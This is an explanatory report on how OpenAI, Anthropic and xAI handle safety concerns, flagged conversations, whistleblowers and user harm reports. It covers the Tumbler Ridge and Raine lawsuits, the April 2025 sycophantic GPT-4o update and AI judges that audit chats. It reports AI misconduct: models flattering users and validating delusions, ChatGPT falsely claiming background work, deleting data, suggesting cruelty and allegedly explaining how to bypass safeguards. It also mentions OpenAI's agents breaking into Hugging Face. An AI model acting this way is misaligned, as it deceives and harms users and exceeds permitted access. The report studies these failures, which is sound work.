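OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers employees, interns and outside workers who provide services to the company. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating the person from colleagues. Staff can report anonymously through an Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them.

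The policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct is a breach of the law or company policy, or a danger to workplace health and safety. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The distinction affects how quickly and thoroughly the company promises to respond.

Suppose an analyst discovers that urgent flags about violence are waiting three days for a reviewer. She would most naturally report this to OpenAI as an AI safety concern, because the company's examples of such concerns include "insufficient mitigations for known misuse or safety risks". For fraud reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assign an investigator and normally update the person who made it within 30 days. It sets no deadline for AI safety concerns and says that its review of them is not a formal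 investigation.

Compliance staff would ask experts whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. They could take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. But they could also find that the right people had already made a business or policy decision. If the head of operations knew about the three-day wait and had accepted it to stay within budget, the review could end without changing the queue.

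There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since compliance staff are not well placed to decide how many reviewers a company needs, and informed people can disagree about how much delay is acceptable. But it works best when executives are unaware of a problem, and is much less useful to an analyst who thinks executives know about it and have made the wrong choice.

She has other options, which the policy treats very differently:

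| What the analyst does | How the policy treats it |
|---|---|
| Raises the delay with her manager or product colleagues | Often the best route for an AI safety concern |
| Uses the Integrity Line | Compliance reviews it with experts, without a deadline |
| Tells a regulator, the police or Congress | Allowed without notifying OpenAI, and protected if she acts in good faith |
| Gives internal figures to a journalist | A media leak counts as misconduct; EU law may protect her in limited circumstances |
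| Shares internal documents with an outside safety group | Not on the list of outside authorities; could count as unauthorised disclosure |

A regulator may have no power to act on what an employee reports. The policy refers staff to the California attorney general's hotline for breaches of SB 53, but that law would not normally cover delays in handling harm reports.

OpenAI asks outside workers, including contract reviewers, to raise a concern with their own employer first unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. It expects the employer to pass the concern on "as appropriate". If a supervisor told a team to close cases unread, for example, a reviewer would normally first report it to the supervisor's company, which has a commercial reason to keep the matter from its client.

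### The dismissals of October 2026

A public dispute over the line between seeking outside advice and leaking began when OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, reported on 1 October that they had allegedly passed information to an external AI safety group.

The three worked on alignment and safety research and had no known role in handling user reports. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and also examined the incident.

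On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and had not been the source of a leak to The Information. They said the company's messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, employees had to guess what was allowed.

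OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said in the statement that a thorough investigation found the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

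Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a clear written rule that managers seldom enforce, especially while staff are working closely with an outside evaluator on an urgent investigation. To judge the dismissals fairly, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and whether OpenAI had let others do the same. The January policy does not settle the matter because it protects reports to public authorities but does not specify how much staff may tell an outside group that is already helping the company.

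The researchers' claim about fear is harder to assess than their account of their own conduct, because they had just lost their jobs and were describing the state of mind of former colleagues. They write in their letter that 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which is some evidence that OpenAI used to tolerate open disagreement. Robinson published his criticism within days of the dismissals, but he had already resigned, so his essay does not show that current employees felt free to do the same.

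Trust and safety staff also sometimes need outside help. An analyst who sees a new form of blackmail might want to ask a former colleague at another company whether the blackmailer is active there, or ask a children's charity how victims usually respond. OpenAI has more reason to restrict these conversations than ones about research, because they could reveal what users have written. But cautious analysts who are unsure what they may share will ask nobody. An approved list of outside contacts would help them more than a general warning about sensitive information.

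## Court cases about conversations that were flagged

Former staff rarely describe individual users, but lawsuits can reveal such details. Before a trial, each side usually has to hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer questions under oath. Two sets of cases against OpenAI concern conversations that its software allegedly flagged before someone died. One follows the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and the other follows the suicide of a 16-year-old in California.

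### Tumbler Ridge, from the flag to the courts

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged her account. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to tell Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

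On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She went on to kill five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

In the table below, a claim is "admitted" if OpenAI has made it, "reported" if journalists learned it from sources, and "alleged" if plaintiffs assert it in court.

| Date | Event | Status |
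|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software flags the account and people review it | Admitted |
| June 2025 | OpenAI considers telling police | Admitted |
| June 2025 | About a dozen staff debate the case, and some urge a referral | Reported |
| June 2025 | The global affairs team overrules investigators who recommended a referral | Alleged; OpenAI denies that the team's head was involved |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account and does not tell police | Admitted |
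| After the ban | Van Rootselaar opens a second account | Admitted; OpenAI says it learned of this only after the shooting |
| 10 February 2026 | She kills eight people and herself | Police account |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI tells Canada's government that it has loosened its referral test | Admitted |
| April 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologises; the first seven lawsuits follow | Public record |
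| 2 September 2026 | People who were at the school file 30 more lawsuits | Public record |
| 21 September 2026 | British Columbia sues | Public record |
| 3 December 2026 | A judge orders the release of most of the chats | Public record |

A spokeswoman told the Journal that the account had not met OpenAI's test for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Eight months passed between the flag and the attack, so a reviewer could have thought Van Rootselaar dangerous and still concluded that the risk was not imminent.

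The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". That finding does not include when the violence might happen, so the investigators could have reached it even if OpenAI is right that the test was not met. In that case, the main fault was in the rule, and training reviewers better would not have fixed it. OpenAI has since changed the rule and said it would refer the same account today, which fits this reading.

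Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented the shooting. According to the Journal, police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI might have prompted them to go back and check for weapons, or they might have treated it as one more report about someone they already knew. But only the police could have combined the chats with that history. OpenAI's reviewers probably didn't know that officers had taken guns from the house.

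Altman wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). OpenAI had already promised specific changes, such as direct police contacts and better detection of returning users, in its February letter to the Canadian government, which was pressing it to act. After meeting the company that month, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would impose changes if OpenAI did not make them "very quickly".

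### The dispute over who decided

The September lawsuits are largely about who had the final say. Their central allegation, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), is that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the global affairs team overruled it. Global affairs handles public relations, public policy and political relationships, and its head is Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. According to one complaint, Lehane or someone under him made the decision and Altman ratified it.

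If this is true, people whose job includes protecting the company's reputation overruled people trained to assess threats. The plaintiffs make the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they think it is true but do not know it firsthand. Lehane is not a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him. He also denied that politics or public relations play any role in such decisions.

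His statement fills a gap in the public record, because OpenAI's job advertisements do not name the executive responsible for the investigators. But in the passages that Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the decision in June 2025 or whether the investigators recommended a referral. Reporting lines cannot show who influenced the decision, since an executive can influence a case without managing the people who work on it. Critics could also raise a milder version of the same objection to Kwon's own role, because a chief strategy officer has to consider the company's interests too.

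British Columbia gives a slightly different version in its lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the province says that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and it cites whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The lawsuit therefore doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's reporting, since both may rely on the same few people.

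The Journal later reported that OpenAI staff had also been alarmed about other violent users. This report makes it less likely that the argument over Van Rootselaar was a one-off. It is weaker evidence of how often leaders reject staff advice in such cases, because employees are more likely to remember the cases that frightened them and tell a reporter about them.

The province wants damages to pay for its recovery from the attack, including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI would need the court's permission to depart from such an order, but not to revise a voluntary promise.

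Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He said the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". The year he gives for his work on the team is before the flag, so his criticism is about self-regulation in general.

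### What the litigation can bring to light

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It said the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also argued that a California court could not compel the police officers, health workers and school officials to give evidence (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*).

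That argument is strongest on whether a warning would have changed anything, because the people who could answer are Canadian. It is weaker on how OpenAI made its decision, because the staff who debated the account, their messages to each other and any record of who approved the outcome are more likely to be in California, where the company is based.

Eby says OpenAI caused the September lawsuits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Mediation might have compensated the victims sooner, but it would probably have kept OpenAI's documents private, so the public may learn more because the talks failed.

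The first large disclosure is due on 8 December 2026. Judge Corley ruled on 3 December that OpenAI and Altman had not shown compelling reasons to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. Conversations about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed.

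Outsiders will then be able to read much of what the reviewers read in June 2025, but they could be misled by knowing what happened afterward, which the reviewers did not. They could also be misled by any chats from the second account, which are not evidence of what the reviewers overlooked, because OpenAI says it did not know that account existed. The plaintiffs need the company's internal messages to learn what employees said to each other.

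The chats are also evidence of how the model behaved. The judge wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. *Mother Jones* magazine reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had given her advice about weapons and how to get past its safeguards. If the report is accurate, a referral would have dealt with one dangerous user but would not have fixed the model.

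Even a full set of internal documents would not show how OpenAI usually handles threats. A family is unlikely to sue over an attack that police prevented, and a threat that reviewers correctly dismissed leaves no victim to sue. If one company got 990 of 1,000 referral decisions right and another got only 500 of 1,000 right, the court files on each company's worst case could look almost identical. Judging the companies fairly would require a random sample of their decisions, including the uneventful ones. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and only a few have become public.

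Comparisons between developers have the same problem. Bond reports that, by NPR's count, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits over harm involving chatbot users before the September complaints, and most concerned ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have worse safeguards, but it has so many users that there would be many cases anyway. No court case appears to have revealed how staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI debated a flagged threat of violence.

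### The Raine case and flags that nobody owned

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm and that the company never intervened. It says 181 of the messages scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.

This sounds as if employees ignored 377 alarms. But a flag can exist without any employee seeing it. When software flags a message, it may do no more than store a category and a score, such as "self-harm, 0.93". Somebody at the company has to build everything that comes next:

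1. **A trigger.** Engineers set the score, or the number of flags in a given period, at which something happens.
2. **An action.** The software might block the reply, show a crisis line or send the conversation to a reviewer.
3. **An owner.** If the action is human review, a particular team has to be responsible for the queue and have time to read it.
4. **A next step.** The reviewer needs someone to contact and permission to contact them.

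Without a trigger, the score stays in a database. Without an owner, conversations can pile up in a queue that every team believes another team is reading. Without a next step, a reviewer may read a desperate message and agree that it is serious, but be able to do nothing except close the case.

A company can have ordinary reasons for storing scores that it does not act on. Its engineers may want to count how often a subject comes up, collect examples to train a better classifier, or run new software silently for a few weeks to see how many false alarms it would raise. These reasons are sensible during a trial period but much harder to defend if the software has been flagging users in danger for months.

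Based on the scores in the complaint, a 90% threshold for action would have caught 23 of the 377 messages, and a 50% threshold would have caught 181. If the family's figures are right, some messages would have met either threshold, so the choice of threshold alone can't explain why nobody stepped in.

Software that judges each message separately can also miss a worrying pattern, such as 20 sad messages in a week from the same teenager, any one of which may mean little on its own. To detect this, the system has to add up the flags for each account. A novelist writing about suicide would also collect many flags, so a person would still have to read the conversation before anyone contacted a family.

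OpenAI's announcements suggest that the fourth step was largely missing when Adam Raine died in April 2025. The company was still not referring self-harm cases to police that August, and it introduced alerts to parents and trusted contacts only later, so a reviewer who had read his messages at the time could not have used those alerts.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a court filing of 25 November 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and that Section 230 protects the company, according to Particle News' *openai disputes liability in teen suicide case*. Section 230 is the US law that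 shields online services from liability for users' posts, and it may not cover a model's own output.

The family's lawyer called the filing disturbing and pointed to chats in which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged the boy from seeking help. Both sides may be describing the same conversations accurately, since a model can recommend a crisis line one day and undermine that advice the next. Even a hundred automatic suggestions inside a private chat would not have alerted a parent. The boy's earlier suicidal thoughts matter to the legal question of what caused his death, but they do not weaken the case for human review, because a reviewer would want to know about a user with that history.

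No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI was responsible. If the case reaches trial, useful evidence would show whether the software produced the 377 flags while he was writing, who could see them, and whether anyone had previously proposed acting on such flags.

### Arguments for and against a lower threshold

Existing law gives companies little guidance on when to warn someone about a user. In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law does not usually require people to warn others about what a third person might do. The California Supreme Court made a well-known exception in the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, holding that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must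 take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

A chatbot company resembles a therapist in that people confide in its product. But a therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask what they meant. A reviewer at the company has only text, and the user may be writing fiction, telling a bad joke or testing the model. However, the reviewer may have weeks of conversation to read, and some users will type things they would never say to a therapist's face.

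People who want earlier referrals can point to Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died after OpenAI applied a strict test for referral. An attacker may not settle on a date until shortly before acting, so a company that waits for evidence that an attack is imminent may find it too late or never. Police can also check things that the company cannot, such as whether the user owns a gun. A referral need not lead to an arrest, since an officer could compare the name with existing records and do nothing, or send someone with mental health training to talk to the family.

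Explaining its caution, OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families. Armed officers who arrive at a home expecting a gunman may hurt a confused or suicidal person who never intended any violence. The person may also lose a job or custody of a child over something they typed in private.

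Frequent referrals could also make users more guarded. If people expect the company to report violent thoughts to the police, some will stop telling the chatbot about them. A good answer might have calmed some of these people or steered them towards treatment, and the company will lose its chance to notice the few who are dangerous. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how large this effect is.

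The disagreement depends heavily on what share of the extra people referred would have attacked someone. In an invented example, police prevent half the attacks they hear about, and one police visit in 500 ends in serious injury. If one in every 100 extra referrals concerns a future attacker, 1,000 referrals would prevent five attacks and cause about two serious injuries, which many people would accept. If the proportion is one in 10,000, preventing a single attack would take 20,000 referrals and cause about 40 serious injuries. No developer has published the real figures, so confident claims on either side are partly guesses.

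A company could lower its threshold for reporting conversations to police without treating every case as an emergency. It could call immediately only when danger is imminent and send less urgent cases to a police unit that specialises in threat assessment, marking them as uncertain and attaching the surrounding conversation. This would reduce the risk of an armed response, but not the intrusion on privacy. It would work only where such units exist and have time to read the reports.

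Privacy law may partly explain why OpenAI's test includes the word "imminent". The US Stored Communications Act restricts what communications providers may disclose, but makes an exception for emergencies in which someone faces death or serious injury and the provider has to act without delay. A company that follows the exception closely will tend to report only urgent cases. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the Act will be less of an obstacle to reporting dangers that are serious but not immediate.

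Eby wants Canada to set one national threshold for every AI company, which would take the decision away from executives with a product to protect. Companies might send police everything, though, if they faced a penalty for staying silent but none for a useless report. In child protection, for example, Amazon's AI division filed more than a million CyberTipline reports in 2025, and police could not act on any of them. A law on violent threats would therefore need to specify what a report must contain as well as when a company must send one, and police would need enough trained people to read the reports.

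## How reports of harm reach the people who train the models

To stop a model from repeating a harmful answer, a company can retrain the model, change the system prompt (standing instructions the company adds to every conversation) or build a classifier that blocks certain requests or replies. The best-documented case of complaints reaching people who could make such changes began in March 2025 with emails to OpenAI's chief executive.

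### The emails of March 2025

That month, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into them, according to the New York Times investigation in Khaleej Times, for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

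OpenAI could not easily tell from a handful of emails how common such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search for signs of distress. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause those signs. If one in 10,000 of those people had written to the company, its leaders would have received 56 emails, which could have looked like isolated oddities.

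OpenAI received another warning in March, from a study its safety researchers conducted with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The safety researchers considered prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea stalled for months, according to extracts from the Times investigation on the MIT Media Lab's website.

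The colleagues' objection was fair, because lonely or unwell people may simply use a chatbot more. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so OpenAI could reasonably have tried one on weak evidence.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

In April OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. During post-training, the company has a model answer prompts, scores the answers using several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's review of what went wrong. Sycophancy means excessive flattery and agreement.

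A useful signal can do harm, as an example with invented scores shows. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main reward signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher if only the main signal counts, but the flattering one scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.6, if both count equally. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever users' ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total weight.

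OpenAI believes the update weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Engineers had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when they examined it separately, so they could have missed the combined effect.

The update then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Why it did not stop the launch |
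|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good, and no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user; also high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide | The update met the safety bar |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked the new version |
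| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model behaved well in conversation | Some testers felt it was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway |

The A/B test had the same weakness as the training because both relied on users' approval. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in the test. Users may also enjoy flattering answers at first but tire of them later, which a short trial might miss.

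Inside OpenAI, the version that won the A/B test was called HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The Model Behavior team, which OpenAI later moved into post-training, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

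The two accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote in its review that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss that problem. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. But if the employees are right, the people who approved the launch could have known specifically what was wrong with HH. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

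### The withdrawal and the new launch rules

OpenAI began releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

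That earlier version, GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had posted were too sycophantic. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose gains in maths, science and coding. The company therefore withdrew the version that had embarrassed it in public, while people in the state described in the March emails went on talking to a model with a milder form of the same fault.

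OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates and their known limitations.

These rules directly address the April decision, in which OpenAI overruled its testers because the numbers were good. But OpenAI did not say who would make the final decision if testers and product managers disagreed again. It also did not mention the March emails or promise a better way for complaints sent to executives or support staff to reach the people who train models. Early trials would bring in more feedback, but mostly from enthusiasts, and someone experiencing a delusion is unlikely to complain about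 it.

GPT-5 became the new default model in August 2025. It flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, and psychiatrists at a Stanford University lab compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems. The lab's director, Nina Vasan, said it still could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

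Some users found the safer model cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the new version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. The goal means that the sort of measure that had favoured HH still mattered a great deal six months later, though it does not prove that the company would overrule its testers again.

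### Routine routes into training

Most feedback never reaches an executive. Ratings are the simplest routine way to pass it on. When a user presses the thumbs-down button, OpenAI combines the rating with many others, and the total can influence the next round of training. This process handles huge volumes of feedback without a reviewer reading anything. But a thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT encouraged someone to stop taking medication or gave a bad recipe.

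A written report contains more detail. Trainers can use it to write a better answer and teach the model to prefer it, or testers can keep the conversation as a test that every later version has to pass. They should not use the same conversation for both, because a model trained on it may pass the test without having learned to handle similar questions.

Either way, the fix has to wait for a new version of the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks. A fault confirmed on a random day would wait five weeks on average for the next update, and longer if engineers had already finalised that update. OpenAI can change a system prompt overnight, as it did that Sunday in April, but this only adds instructions and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

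Reports of harm also reach training through the staff who write the rules for the model's behaviour. In May 2026 OpenAI worked with mental health experts to revise those rules and its training so that ChatGPT would notice danger that builds up gradually. Vasan had described this weakness, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025, after Adam Raine's parents sued, that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can consult these notes in a later chat, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

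OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk cases. Within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI's announcement did not give the starting rates, so the absolute gains are unclear. A 50% relative improvement could take a model from 60 safe answers in 100 to 90, or from 20 to 30.

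Reports can also lead to changes in the software around the model. Anthropic uses both investigators' findings and reports of abuse to improve its classifiers. Suppose investigators discover that fraudsters are asking Claude for a new style of message from a fake bank. Staff can write a rule describing the pattern, generate artificial examples and train a classifier on them without changing Claude, which probably takes less time than retraining a large model. A classifier is less suited to a fault like flattery, which can appear across thousands of answers that each look harmless.

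Engineers on Anthropic's safeguards team also tell researchers about patterns of abuse, but Anthropic has not published an example of a user report that led to a change in Claude's training. Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have published one for their chatbots either.

### AI judges that look for misbehaviour

A company does not have to wait for complaints. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models as "AI judges" to search old ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. The method has three steps:

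1. **Find conversations that went badly.** The judge looks for users whose mood worsens, perhaps because they become upset, discouraged or annoyed.
2. **Diagnose the cause.** It considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and supports its answer with quotations.
3. **Group the results.** Models cluster and summarise the diagnoses, so that staff see recurring faults instead of millions of separate chats.

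The judges found a range of faults. In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, citing old sources, and repeated the mistake when the user questioned it. In another, ChatGPT promised to finish a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. It also responded to an ambiguous request by writing an Excel macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost data.

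Some cases involved harm to someone outside the conversation. When a user wanted to make a girl cry, ChatGPT suggested increasingly harsh tactics. It also polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a request common in romance scams. Sheahan classes the second case as possible misuse by the user, which could lead to action against the account. The same search can therefore find cases for both the people who train the model and trust and safety staff.

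Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. The judges also reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o and making fewer untrue statements. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o3 and o1. It found more real problems without raising too many false alarms, and its 0-to-7 severity scores were closer to the experts' scores.

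If the mood worsens in only a few conversations, most breaches will occur in the others, even if the rate is twice as high where it worsens. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of a million conversations, and 2% of those contain a breach, compared with 1% of the rest. The judges could find 1,000 breaches in the conversations where the mood worsened, but another 9,500 would be in conversations they never examined closely. The method is good at revealing kinds of fault, for which a few examples may be enough, but it cannot show how many faults there are.

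It would also be weakest on the problem of spring 2025, because a man who believes that ChatGPT has helped him discover a new law of physics may become happier with every message, at least until the belief collapses. The judges found some faults that users seemed not to notice, but they started from conversations in which the mood had worsened. They read only chats that users' settings allowed OpenAI to use for improving its models, so they missed people who had opted out, perhaps because they discuss private matters. Because the judges work on old conversations, they help later users more than the person in the chat.

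Sheahan writes that OpenAI looks at users' mood to choose which conversations to examine, but does not train the model to improve their mood. A model rewarded for cheering people up might learn to flatter them, which would repeat OpenAI's mistake from April 2025.

Sheahan says the findings can expose gaps in the Model Spec or in research, prompt safety work and "inform escalation where appropriate". She does not describe any specific change to ChatGPT that resulted from them.

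Anthropic used a tool designed to protect privacy to examine about 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might weaken people's grip on reality or distort their values. The most common severe problem was potential "reality distortion", found in about one conversation in 1,300, or roughly 1,150 conversations in the sample. Because this kind of search does not depend on the user's mood, it has a better chance of finding a contented user with a growing delusion. However, it measures the potential for harm and cannot confirm that anyone was harmed.

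### Grok and pressure from outside

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what happens when warnings reach a company and little changes until the public and regulators intervene. The social network X, which belongs to the same group, lets users tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. From spring 2025, people asked it to "undress" women in photographs. In June of that year, a post on X complaining about this kind of request drew more than 27 million views.

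X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, but found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Two people told the Post that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

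That number covers a team whose job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it does not include everyone at xAI or X who moderated content. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, compares it with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, but she takes the headcount from the Post and does not confirm it independently.

xAI's changes to Grok's training ran counter to the warnings. The company had once told the people who label Grok's outputs to skip sexual material, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had relaxed that rule, two people told the Post. A worker on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. The labellers could see the problem, but they took instructions from managers who, by these accounts, wanted a less restricted product.

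The company also lost people who might have connected complaints to training. Devin Kim, an engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that three leaders announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal: the head of product safety and the heads of two post-training groups, one for safety and one for personality. A source told Gold that Elon Musk, who runs the company, had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok.

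In December xAI added its image-editing tools to X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

On 1 January a user complained that the feature had no proper protection for children. An xAI employee thanked the user publicly and wrote that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. xAI itself made no statement for days. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that the apology news outlets quoted from Grok had been written at a user's request. Neither that apology nor ChatGPT's assurance to Allan Brooks that staff would review his conversation is reliable evidence of what the company behind the chatbot planned to do.

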